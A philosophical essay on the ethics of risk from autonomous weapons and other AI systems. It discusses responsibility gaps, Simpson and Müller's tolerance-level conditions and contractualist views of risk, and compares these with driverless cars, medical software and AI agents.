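A government that knows its munition will occasionally hit a lorry is responsible when it does, just as the drug company owes its patients compensation without being to blame. According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), such a government might also owe an explanation. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver must answer to the parents, because he caused the death and had a duty to guard against such accidents. The driver can simply say that he took care but what happened was beyond his control. He would be to blame, though, if he dismissed the death as bad luck that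 had nothing to do with him. Having to answer differs from strict liability, under which the driver would have to pay however careful he had been.

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, since engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have to answer for the same accident. In practice, each could blame the others. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a review of the debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems, Oimann (2023) makes the related objection that some other attempts to deny the gap show that engineers are responsible for a weapon's design, but not how anyone can be responsible for the particular harm it does in use. A government could reduce the practical problem of shifting blame by naming an official in advance who must answer to the families.

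### Whether a weapon is like a bridge

People who cross a bridge have accepted a small risk, expect to benefit, and run similar risks whenever they travel. One could object that none of this is true of civilians who face an enemy's robots. Simpson and Müller illustrate the objection with a closer comparison, based on the children's book *The Wind in the Willows*. If only toads had cars, the moles and badgers would face a new danger that they had not agreed to and did not benefit from. Someone, usually a toad, would be to blame each time a car hit one of them. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians do benefit if the robots are less dangerous to them than soldiers would be.

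Another difference is that a munition, unlike a bridge, is designed to kill people. This does not by itself make every mistake blameworthy. Few people would blame a careful artillery gunner for every shell that the wind carries off course.

The purpose of a weapon affects its tolerance level, because the level depends partly on the system's value. A bridge is nearly always useful, but a weapon that helps an aggressor conquer his neighbour does harm, so it cannot justify even a small risk to civilians. And if soldiers who defend a just cause keep their right not to be attacked, as some philosophers believe, the aggressor's weapon violates rights even when it hits only the soldiers he targeted. Engineers can measure how often a weapon makes mistakes, but they cannot call it reliable enough without assuming something about whether the war is just. Simpson and Müller accept that their conditions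 are necessary but not sufficient for the just use of a weapon.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a different objection, that an appeal to reasonable standards comes close to assuming what Simpson and Müller need to prove. People broadly agree on what a careful bridge engineer does, but they still dispute what counts as reasonable care with AI. Blame is also harder to divide than it is with a bridge, where it is usually clear whether the builder or the truck driver made the mistake. Oimann points out that the developers of an autonomous weapon make some of the targeting decisions that its users would once have made.

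This objection shows that Simpson and Müller's scheme cannot settle who is to blame until people have agreed on what each person involved has to do. It leaves open whether someone could set a tolerance level for an AI weapon.

### Who sets the level

Suppose a defence ministry allows a munition to hit one civilian lorry for every twenty military vehicles, because a more cautious version would let too many of the enemy escape. If the manufacturer meets this standard and the commander follows the manual, but a lorry driver dies, the ministry might say that nobody is to blame.

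Simpson and Müller's argument doesn't support the ministry. They define the tolerance level as the reliability that morality requires, and nobody is to blame for failing to do more than morality requires. The ministry's figure is only an estimate of that level, and perhaps a self-serving one. If the figure is too lax, the ministry is to blame, even if the manufacturer and the commander are not. The philosopher Erich Riesen similarly says in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that an international body that allowed too many civilian deaths would be culpable for them.

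Simpson and Müller treat people's willingness to pay for a system as a sign that they consider it valuable overall. This is reasonable for a public bridge, since many taxpayers who fund it also drive across it. But the taxpayers who fund a munition seldom live where it might hit a lorry by mistake, and the people who live there usually can't vote in the country that launches it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that requiring the risk to be as low as technology allows may encourage people to leave the decision to engineers. The engineers might honestly believe they had done all anyone could expect, while the public disagreed. Courts have faced a similar problem in medical negligence cases, where they have begun to move away from relying only on what the profession considers proper, partly because professional opinion may reflect the profession's own interests.

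Simpson and Müller want governments to test and inspect the weapons before licensing them, rather than leave this to manufacturers. But a defence ministry that licenses weapons for its own forces is both the regulator and the customer. Its claim that nobody is to blame would be more believable if people who gained nothing from the weapon had checked the figure.

### When nobody knows the failure rate

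A commander who launches an untested munition over a busy road acts recklessly even if the munition happens to meet the tolerance level, because she has no good reason to think it does. Simpson and Müller's argument therefore does not justify her action.

Müller says that whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war is an empirical question, and so not a reason to ban them. He is right that not knowing the answer doesn't prove the weapons are bad, but it doesn't entitle anyone to use them either. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that those who oppose a ban must show that the weapons can comply. They cannot show this by pointing to crimes by soldiers, because those crimes are not evidence that a machine would do better.

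A measured rate also has to match the conditions of use. The specification for the bridge states a temperature range and a maximum load. If Wood is right that reliability depends on the task, the setting and the user, a weapon's tolerance level must specify all three. An average can also hide where mistakes are concentrated. A munition might make very few mistakes overall, but nearly all of them in one poor district where farmers drive old army lorries. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the designers and users of an opaque system may be unable to know that it is unfair in this way.

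A commander can sometimes limit the possible harm enough that she doesn't need to know a munition's error rate. Suppose one civilian lorry a week uses a remote road, at an unpredictable hour, and the munition stays in the air for twenty minutes. The chance that the lorry is there during the flight is about 1 in 500, so even a munition that attacked every lorry it saw would hit one only about once in 500 launches. The commander must know the traffic, but her scouts can learn that by watching the road, which is much easier than finding out how a neural network will behave. On a market road there is nearly always a lorry in view, so she cannot estimate the danger without knowing how often the munition mistakes one for a target.

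## Whether the risk of failure is fairly shared

Even if everyone knew a munition's error rate and the traffic on the road, it would still matter who bore the risk. Suppose country B attacks country A with robots instead of soldiers. B's soldiers stay safely at home, while A's civilians face machines that sometimes mistake them for targets. B seems to have moved the danger of war from its own soldiers to A's civilians, who never agreed to bear it and can't be compensated if they are killed.

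Simpson and Müller raise, and then answer, the objection that one side in a war, B, may not use robots to protect its soldiers at the expense of civilians on the other side, A. The objection applies whichever side has the better cause, so it holds even if B's soldiers have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller assume that only B has robots, because an exchange of similar risks between the two sides might count as fair. Anyone who accepts the objection will conclude that the tolerance level for robots must be strict enough that someone is to blame for every civilian they kill.

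### The Precaution Thesis

The objection draws on a principle from *Contractualism and risk imposition* (Lenman 2008). According to contractualism, a moral theory developed mainly by T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a rule only because of what it does to her, so a million people with headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh the complaint of one person who would die.

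Lenman's Precaution Thesis requires people who expose others to risk to take all reasonable precautions against harm, and to do so in a way they could justify to each person by that person's own reasons. They must aim their precautions "at the safety of each affected person", not just at the lowest total harm.

Lenman illustrates the difference with 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying if nobody intervenes, so 40 deaths are expected. He compares two policies for helping them, E and F, and Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

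| Policy | What happens to each person's risk | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

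Anyone who counts only deaths prefers F to E. But under F, one million people face five times the risk they would have faced if nobody had done anything, so ten of them will die rather than two. They can reasonably ask why they should be in more danger so that strangers can be in less. Madeleine Hayenhjelm, who has surveyed the ethics of risk with Jonathan Wolff, calls this the aggregation worry. According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, adding up expected benefits also leaves no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own gain and exposing someone else to it.

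G is unequal too, but it puts nobody in more danger than before. Nobody is worse off under G than under E, because half the population has the same risk under both policies and the other half has none under G. Simpson and Müller think that using robots in war resembles G, because B's soldiers escape the risk altogether and the risk to A's civilians falls but doesn't disappear.

H has the same number of expected deaths as G but spreads them evenly, so the Precaution Thesis requires H whenever it is available. Simpson and Müller say H is not available here. An army that fights with robots takes its soldiers out of danger, while civilians have to stay where the fighting is.

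One could still object that G is unequal. Simpson and Müller reply that only an extreme egalitarian would let equality override everything else. Such a person would have to oppose making some people safer whenever it was impossible to make everyone safer, and would have told Oskar Schindler not to rescue anyone from the Holocaust unless he could rescue everyone. People who give priority to the worst off, as John Rawls did, would welcome G if H is impossible, since those still at risk are safer than they were.

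### The two conditions

To say when robots resemble G instead of F, Simpson and Müller compare two risks. They call a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human force r1, and the same civilian's risk from a force that includes robots r2. The robots' tolerance level then has to meet two conditions:

1. r2 must be lower than r1.
2. r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

The more demanding condition sets the required level. Engineers would have to build a robot that never attacked a civilian if they could, but otherwise "the best we can do is good enough".

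To answer the complaint that civilians gain nothing, Simpson and Müller compare them to villagers in a valley where floods sometimes drown people. The council builds a dam, which could burst. This is a new danger, and perhaps nobody asked the villagers about it, but they are better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the river was. Likewise, robots are a new danger to A's civilians, but the civilians gain if soldiers would have been a greater one.

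The first condition is stricter than some writers on war would accept. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin have proposed what Jeff McMahan calls the "priority of combatants", the view that soldiers may use tactics that increase the danger to enemy civilians in order to reduce their own. If Simpson and Müller are wrong to reject this view, armies could sometimes use robots even when r2 is higher than r1.

They are less clear about how much risk soldiers should accept to make civilians safer still. H may be impossible, but B has options besides sending an ordinary army or keeping every soldier at home. It could put a few scouts near the road to check each vehicle before the munition dives. The scouts might get shot, but fewer lorry drivers would die. If r2 is already below r1 without the scouts, the first condition is satisfied, and the second doesn't clearly require B to send them, because scouts are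 not a technology.

BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) recommends that when some people have to run a risk on behalf of others, we look for qualified volunteers, or for people who will accept extra pay on terms that don't exploit them. This principle was meant for nurses and other frontline workers, but the description fits soldiers in a volunteer army far better than it fits lorry drivers in the country they attack. Since Simpson and Müller base their second condition on the duty to take reasonable precautions, they have good reason to read it as covering scouts as well as software. It is much harder to say how much danger a precaution may put soldiers in before it stops being reasonable.

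### Compared with what?

The dam differs from the robots because the council didn't make the river flood, whereas B is the source of the danger whether it sends soldiers or robots. A gang that used to break shopkeepers' arms cannot justify breaking their fingers by pointing out that broken arms are worse. So r1 can justify the robots only if B would have been entitled to send the soldiers. If an all-human attack would have killed far too many civilians for a minor target, a robot attack that killed slightly fewer might merely be a smaller wrong. Simpson and Müller can accept this, because they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

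An all-human force may also be the wrong comparison when an army has remotely piloted drones. Simpson and Müller note that drones redistribute risk as robots do, because they take the pilots out of danger but not the civilians. They therefore require drones, too, to be less dangerous to civilians than an all-human force. But suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers on foot would wrongly kill 30 of the 100,000 civilians in a region, robots would kill 18, and drones with human pilots would kill 12. The robots would easily meet the first condition, even though B could also keep its soldiers safe by using drones, which would kill fewer civilians.

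The second condition rules out this choice only if it requires the army to use the safest technology it has for the mission. If it requires only that engineers build the safest robot they can, they may meet it with a robot that is still less safe than a drone. The broader reading fits contractualism better. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's view that people can reasonably reject a risk if those who impose it could get a similar benefit with less risk.

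Defenders of robots can reply that drones are not always an alternative. Drones need a radio link, and if the enemy jams it, the army must choose between sending robots, sending soldiers and not attacking. Whether drones have been safer for civilians than other weapons is also disputed. The right baseline is therefore the safest force that could carry out the mission, and it may change from week to week as the enemy's jamming improves.

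Sometimes the alternative to attacking with robots is not attacking at all. Suppose B's voters would never tolerate hundreds of dead soldiers, so B would have stayed at peace without robots. Then A's civilians gain nothing from robots killing fewer of them than soldiers would have. The robots expose them to more risk than they would have faced in ordinary life. They are in the position of the unlucky million under Lenman's policy F.

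Simpson and Müller treat this worry separately, as a "threshold objection", which they consider serious and do not claim to answer. They add that robots would defeat McMahan's hope that encouraging soldiers to refuse to fight in unjust wars would make such wars less common. But the first condition could cover much of the objection if r1 meant the risk civilians would face without robots, whether or not soldiers would have been sent instead. The same change would strengthen the case for robots in other situations. If a government would use robots to stop a massacre but wouldn't send troops, r1 would be the risk civilians face from the massacre.

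Scholars disagree about how many additional wars there would be. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips 2021) discusses Heather Roff's argument that even a defensive war becomes disproportionate if a state fights it with autonomous weapons. She thinks the weapons would embitter the enemy, making peace harder to reach, and would lead other states into an arms race, making wars easier to fight and therefore more likely. Phillips answers that just war theory already forbids fighting when diplomacy would work, so states that respect this rule won't go to war merely because it has become easier. He expects the weapons to belong mostly to large, stable democracies, whose bureaucracies would prevent rash use. He also says that any lopsided war causes bitterness, and that most modern wars are already lopsided.

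His last reply is reasonable, but the others assume too much. The rule about last resort restrains only governments that follow it, and Roff worries about what governments will do when they have less to lose by breaking it. The munitions that may already have hunted people autonomously in Libya were not used by a large, stable democracy. None of this shows how many more wars to expect, so a planner applying the first condition to a whole policy of building robots has to guess. The condition is easier to apply to a single operation that an army would clearly have carried out anyway.

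### Fewer mistakes, more strikes

A government may also use a safer weapon so often that civilians end up in more danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an all-human force would make 1,000 strikes and wrongly kill a civilian in 1 per cent of them, causing 10 deaths. Robots wrongly kill a civilian in only 0.5 per cent of strikes, but because each strike is cheap and risks no soldiers, commanders order 3,000, and 15 civilians die. If 100,000 civilians live in the area and share the risk equally, r1 is 10 in 100,000 and r2 is 15 in 100,000.

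If a weapon divides the error rate by some number, the risk to civilians exceeds its earlier level once commanders multiply their strikes by more than that number. For example, if the weapon halves the error rate and commanders go from 1,000 strikes to 2,000, civilians face the same risk as before.

Simpson and Müller define r1 and r2 as a person's risk from an army's operations, not as the chance that a given strike goes wrong, so their first condition correctly rules out the 3,000 strikes. But people are likely to misapply it, because manufacturers can measure the error rate per strike, while no trial can establish how many targets a general will want to attack two years later. A licence that certified the weapon but did not limit the number of strikes would not guarantee that r2 stayed below r1.

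The additional strikes might make civilians safer in other ways. They could end the war months earlier, or destroy guns that would otherwise have shelled a town. Anyone who defends the strikes on these grounds has to compare civilian deaths over the whole campaign with and without the robots. That is the right comparison, but it requires predicting the course of a war, and such a prediction is much less certain than an error rate.

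### Whose risk has to fall

Robots resemble G only if they reduce the risk to every civilian, not just the average risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900,000 civilians live in A's cities and 100,000 in a border district. Soldiers would expose all of them to a 1 in 10,000 risk of being wrongly killed, so about 100 would die. Robots would reduce the risk to 1 in 50,000 in the cities but raise it to 1 in 2,500 in the border district, where farmers drive old army lorries. About 18 people would die in the cities and 40 in the border district. The average risk would be more than two fifths lower than with soldiers, but people in the border district would face four times the risk. This is policy F again, though it would look like G in a report that gave only the average.

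The legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds that people who impose a risk must describe it in the way that is gravest for its potential victims. In his example, discussed in a Jotwell review, a mining company that owes a justification to coal miners in West Virginia must consider the danger in the mine, not the lower risk to everyone who lives in coal country. By the same reasoning, B must calculate r2 separately for the farmers. The reviewer asks where this stops, and whether the company must also consider inattentive miners, or miners who choose not to wear safety equipment. The same difficulty arises in war. A man who drives past a military checkpoint every night is in more danger than his neighbours, and if B divided A's people finely enough, it could nearly always find someone for whom robots are worse than soldiers.

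A workable rule might require B to separate groups when it knows, or could discover at reasonable cost, that they face greater danger. This would protect the farmers, whose lorries are easy to test. But their protection would then depend on what B knows, and contractualists disagree about whether that should matter.

### Before and after someone is harmed

Endörfer describes a disagreement among contractualists about when to judge a risk. *Ex ante* contractualists consider people's complaints before anyone knows who will be harmed, so each person objects only to a risk. *Ex post* contractualists consider the complaints people will have afterwards, when somebody can be expected to have suffered the full harm.

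His main example is air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths without ever flying, and each has a 1 in a million chance over a lifetime of being hit by debris from a plane. Before any debris falls, each has a tiny complaint, which the passengers' interest in flying outweighs. Afterwards, about ten people will have terrible injuries, which are worse than any passenger's lost holiday. *Ex post* contractualism therefore seems to forbid flying. Elizabeth Ashford objects that it also seems to forbid many other ordinary activities, which brings back the problem of paralysis. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*, Fried (2015) argues that ordinary risky conduct presents contractualists with the trade-offs they are committed to rejecting, in which small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

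The *ex post* view is a serious obstacle to using robots mainly when the alternative is peace. It seems to support a strict tolerance level for robots because somebody will be dead, while B's soldiers will merely have been spared a danger. But if B would otherwise have sent soldiers, they would have killed civilians too, and a person killed by a soldier and a person killed by a robot both have the strongest possible complaint. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, Scanlon appeals to the number of people on each side, which favours the robots if they kill fewer civilians.

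The *ex post* view also has trouble explaining what is wrong with policy F. People die under both E and F, but fewer die under F. If the complaints of the dead are equally strong and we should choose the policy with fewer of them, F is better. To defend the unlucky million, one has to point out that F raises their risk while lowering everyone else's, and they have this complaint before anyone dies. So Simpson and Müller's argument fits much better with the *ex ante* view.

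Johann Frick has given the best-known defence of that view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless someone vaccinates them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. A doctor treating only one child, Ann, ought to choose the second vaccine for Ann's sake. If a healthy life has a value of 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for Ann and the second 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so a doctor who gives them all the second vaccine can tell each of them afterwards that she did what was best for that child given what she knew.

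An army could say something very similar to A's civilians. If r2 is below r1 for each of them, then each has reason to prefer the robots before the campaign begins, and we can conclude this without adding up deaths.

Rüger finds the argument seductive, but he thinks it makes too much depend on ignorance. In one of his counterexamples, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. He will either shoot and kill the person in the one box made of ordinary glass, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, whose breaking glass will permanently disfigure the people inside. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she should live, since her complaint against dying is much stronger than anyone else's complaint against being disfigured. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Suppose a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out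 of 10. Letting the villain kill the person in the ordinary box then has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage, against 9.52 for the alternative. On Frick's view, we should then let one person die to spare 25 others a much smaller harm, merely because nobody can see who that person is.

The farmers with the old army lorries could be in Zeta's position. If B knows that its munition misclassifies these lorries as military vehicles, the farmers have a strong complaint. If B has never checked, then as far as anyone knows, every civilian has the same low risk, and the farmers' complaint seems to vanish. An army could then make its weapons look fairer by testing them less. Frick has a partial answer, because in a similar case about vaccines he requires only that there be justifiable limits on what people spend to find out who is at special risk. An army that skipped a cheap test with old lorries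 could not appeal to such limits, but one that declined to test every vehicle in A might be able to.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer suggests instead that people should discount complaints by how likely a harm objectively is, not by how likely it seems to someone who lacks information. On that view, the farmers would presumably have a strong complaint even before anyone discovered the fault, since the software already determines that it will attack their lorries. This matches the intuition that they are the losers under F all along. But the view is less helpful to a commander, who has to decide based on what she can find out.

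### When many people die at once

Neither way of judging a risk works well for software that makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two weapons operate near a town of 10,000 people. One makes isolated mistakes, and each inhabitant has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed in a year. The other works perfectly except for a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a fault will make it kill everyone in the town. Each person's risk, and therefore r2, is the same for both weapons, so they are equal under a test based only on each person's own chance of dying.

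Yet the first weapon will almost certainly kill someone, while the second is very unlikely to. Endörfer's version of *ex post* contractualism gives a harm full weight only when it is foreseeable that somebody will suffer it, so it could imply that the first weapon is harder to justify than the second. Many people would say the reverse, because the second might wipe out the town.

Contractualists can explain part of this without adding up deaths. A woman in the town may care whether her children outlive her and whether anyone will be left to carry on her life's work, which gives her reasons of her own to object to the second weapon. There is also a practical reason to object to it. The army can withdraw the first weapon once three or four deaths show that something is wrong, but the second may destroy the town before anyone notices a fault. A low r2 is therefore not enough for weapons that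 share software, and armies have reason to limit how many of them can fail together, for example by using only a few at a time.

### What the survivors are owed

Suppose r2 was lower than r1 for everyone, and a robot then maims a farmer. B could tell him that he had accepted a good bargain, or would have if asked. Endörfer thinks this kind of answer is callous. In a version of the air travel case, an Amish farmer called Jeb loses his left arm to falling debris. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. At odds of one in a million, the expected compensation is 50 cents for each person under the flight path. It would be outrageous to treat 50 cents as full compensation for Jeb, but a purely *ex ante* view cannot explain why people like him should get $500,000 after the accident rather than 50 cents before it, since the two have the same expected value.

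Defenders of the *ex ante* view can say that cautious people would prefer the insurance, or that everyone has a duty to help the injured. Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger payment in advance would satisfy cautious people too. A duty to help might require getting Jeb to hospital but not paying for an artificial arm, and if it required compensating him for his whole loss, *ex post* contractualists could allow flying as well.

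A lower risk benefits A's civilians, just as the 50 cents benefits Jeb. That benefit may be enough to make using the robots permissible, but B still owes something to the people the robots maim. Compensation is more limited here than in Jeb's case because it cannot restore the dead. However generous it is, it therefore cannot replace either of Simpson and Müller's conditions.

### A risk nobody can estimate

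All of this assumes that somebody knows r1 and r2. Simpson and Müller call the question of which will be greater deep and difficult. Arkin expects robots to be safer for civilians than soldiers are, while the roboticist Noel Sharkey has argued the opposite.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) distinguishes decisions in which people know the probabilities from decisions in which they don't. He thinks nearly all real decisions are of the second kind, even when experts supply exact figures. For a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the greater part of the danger. A's civilians are in this position. If B's engineers announce that r2 is 3 in 100,000, a farmer in A has to wonder how likely the engineers are to be mistaken and whether they are telling the truth.

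Watching the robots in action may not settle the question either. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which causes cancer in five more people per thousand. The first causes a cancer that hardly anyone otherwise gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent, so doctors can detect the increase but cannot tell which patients the chemical harmed. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, and nobody can distinguish this from chance. Hansson rejects the idea that undetectable harms don't matter. Even very sensitive studies could miss a chemical that killed one in every hundred people exposed to it.

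The victims of robots can resemble both the first group and the third. Investigators may be certain that a munition killed a particular lorry driver. But to find out whether r2 is below r1, they need to estimate how many civilians soldiers would have killed in the same campaign. If soldiers would have killed about 100 and the robots killed 105, the difference could easily be due to chance. Over many campaigns, the robots might kill hundreds more people than soldiers would have, without the difference being detectable in any single campaign.

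B might answer that it has to act on its best estimate, because refusing to use robots is also a risk. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill between 20 and 40 civilians per 100,000 and robots between 5 and 45, and the middle of each range is the most likely figure. The robots look better, with 25 deaths against 30 for soldiers, and an army that waits for proof may let people die in the meantime. This is a fair point if the estimate is honest and nobody could easily improve it.

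Hansson, however, gives a reason to be more careful when the stakes are high. A man who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, and still refuse to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger. B's generals would be inconsistent if they demanded that much certainty about dangers to themselves but accepted far less about dangers to A's civilians. Often they could also narrow the range. If another month of realistic trials would show whether the true figure for robots is nearer 5 or 45, a general who launches without running those trials has not taken all reasonable precautions.

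## Civilian uses: driverless cars, medicine and AI agents

Civilian AI systems can also harm people who never agreed to use them, but companies and regulators can often count the failures and compare them with how people manage without the system. Whether a use is permissible also depends on how much harm each failure does and whether it can be undone. Suppose two systems each make one mistake in 10,000 jobs. One books a traveller's hotel for the wrong night, and she changes the booking. The other sends a clinic's patient records to a stranger, and the clinic can't make them private again. An error rate that is fine for the booking system may be far too high for the clinic's.

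It also matters whether the people at risk agreed to it and whether they gain anything. The clinic's manager chose the software and saves money with it, while the patients may never have heard of it. Their lack of consent doesn't make the use wrong, since driving is permissible even though it endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk, but the manager owes them a justification. She has a good one if the clinic's old filing system leaked more records, but a poor one if she could have bought a safer program for the same price.

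How far a mistake spreads depends partly on whether anyone can stop it. A clerk who checks each message before it goes out will catch some leaks of patient data. But if ten thousand clinics use the same program, one fault can expose all their patients' data overnight, before anyone has learned from the first leak.

The table compares four civilian uses by these features.

| | Driverless taxi | Eye-screening software | AI agent doing office work | AI agent with advanced hacking skills |
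| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of harm | Death or serious injury | Loss of sight | Lost data, leaked secrets, unauthorised payments | Break-ins to widely used systems |
| Reversibility | None for a death | Good if a later test finds the disease in time | Good with backups, none for leaks | Poor, since stolen data stays stolen |
| Consent | Passengers only | The patient, if someone tells her | The user, but no outsiders | The user, but not the owners of the systems attacked |
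| Benefit to those exposed | Fewer crashes, if the car is safer | An examination she might otherwise miss | Mostly for the user | Better security, if defenders find flaws first |
| Available alternative | A human driver | A specialist, or often no examination | A person or an older model | Human experts or an older model |
| Can it be stopped? | Yes, but perhaps too late | Yes, a doctor can order another test | Yes, if someone notices | Access yes, but not a attack method already released |
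| Failures singly or together | Mostly singly, but one update reaches every car | The same software misses the same signs everywhere | Both | Together, since one flaw can affect millions of machines |

Adding up a column does not give a meaningful score, because how much each entry matters depends on the others. A pedestrian's lack of consent matters much less if the driverless taxi makes her safer, and a patient's signed consent means little if nobody has measured how often the software is wrong.

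### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent) and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types of crash. In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, the same group put the rates for all injury crashes at 0.6 per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers.

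The drop in pedestrian injuries is important morally as well as statistically. If the cars had protected their passengers by endangering pedestrians, the pedestrians could have objected. But even people who never ride in a Waymo seem to be safer around one than around an average driver.

The comparison has limits. Waymo employees did the analysis, although they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator. Many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so researchers must estimate how many there are. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. The results also provide little evidence about safety in snow or on country roads, where these cars had driven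 few miles or none.

The 56.7 million miles are also too few to show that the cars kill fewer people. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have killed only about 0.6 people over that distance, and even with no deaths, it would be far short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from cars that cause far fewer injuries, but this is an inference, and it would fail if the cars' rare mistakes were unusually deadly.

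Before such figures existed, Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how safe driverless cars should be before they go on sale. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared releasing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran the comparison for 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how fast people adopted the cars and how fast the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over thirty years.

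A simple calculation illustrates the benefit and the risk of releasing driverless cars early. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads and driverless cars cover a tenth of the miles. Cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save about 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90 per cent safer would save about 3,600. If releasing the less safe cars first doesn't delay the safer ones, it saves 400 lives in each year of waiting. But if an early crash turned the public against the technology, each resulting year without the safer cars would cancel nine years of those savings.

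In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis the following year.

The RAND model also counts only total deaths, so a regulator cannot use it to check whether cars that are 10 per cent safer overall are more dangerous for cyclists. Waymo's results make the choice easier than it looked in 2017, because a city can now ask for cars that are much more than 10 per cent safer without waiting decades for them. But those results don't justify another company putting an untested car on the road.

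### Would the objections to weapons condemn cars too?

It can seem inconsistent to permit driverless cars that occasionally kill someone but condemn autonomous weapons for doing the same. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that almost every objection to the weapons would also count against the cars. Both can malfunction or be hacked. Weapons have to tell fighters from civilians, but cars have to make difficult judgments too, such as interpreting a police officer's hand signals, anticipating drivers who break the rules, and perhaps deciding whether they may exceed the speed limit by 10 per cent.

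Dombrovszki finds the same double standard in the debate about responsibility. When a driverless car kills someone, it may be just as hard to decide whether to blame the manufacturer, the owner or nobody. Yet philosophers who write about driverless cars usually try to solve this problem so that people can use the cars, while many who write about weapons treat it as a reason for a ban. He concludes that people should accept both technologies or reject both, unless someone finds a morally relevant difference between them.

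The reasoning works well against any objection that one feature is enough to make a machine impermissible. If a responsibility gap always made a machine impermissible, it would rule out a driverless taxi that hardly ever hurt anyone. Someone who accepts the taxi therefore has to give up the general claim or explain why the gap is worse in war. But the reasoning doesn't show that autonomous weapons are permissible, since one could just as consistently reject the taxi, and Dombrovszki says he isn't trying to defend such weapons.

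The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser noticed the problem in 2015 and tried to develop an objection that applies only to weapons. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He kills only enemy soldiers and obeys the laws of war, but he never treats the harm he does as a reason to hold back. They argue that if sending him into battle is troubling, sending a machine is equally troubling, since a machine can't act for moral reasons either.

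A driverless car can't act for moral reasons, and it may have to choose which of two people to hit. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser give two reasons for treating it differently from an autonomous weapon. People build the cars to make travel safer, and the cars will rarely face such choices, while an autonomous weapon makes lethal decisions as part of its normal use. They add that if these reasons don't distinguish cars from weapons, they can accept an argument that rules out both, because perhaps no autonomous system is fit to decide who lives and dies.

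Dombrovszki replies to the point about frequency that combatants are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of non-combatants should count, and that weapons and cars differ only slightly on that measure. This misses the objection to the sociopath, who kills only legitimate targets. Anyone who finds him troubling already thinks that lawful killings count. Dombrovszki's reply about the chain of command is better. He says that commanders need the right intention but soldiers may not. If so, an officer who launches a machine for good reasons has met the requirement, much as a car's designers have if they built it to prevent crashes.

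On the question of purpose, he says that a country defending itself may use weapons, and that the aim of autonomous ones could be to protect civilians and end the war sooner. That is true of some wars. He answers the objection that many wars are unjust by saying that a moral theory has to assume people will generally follow its rules. Philosophers may assume this when they work out what the rules should be, but regulators cannot assume it when they decide which machines to allow. Road safety officials, for example, put up crash barriers because they know that some people will drive too fast.

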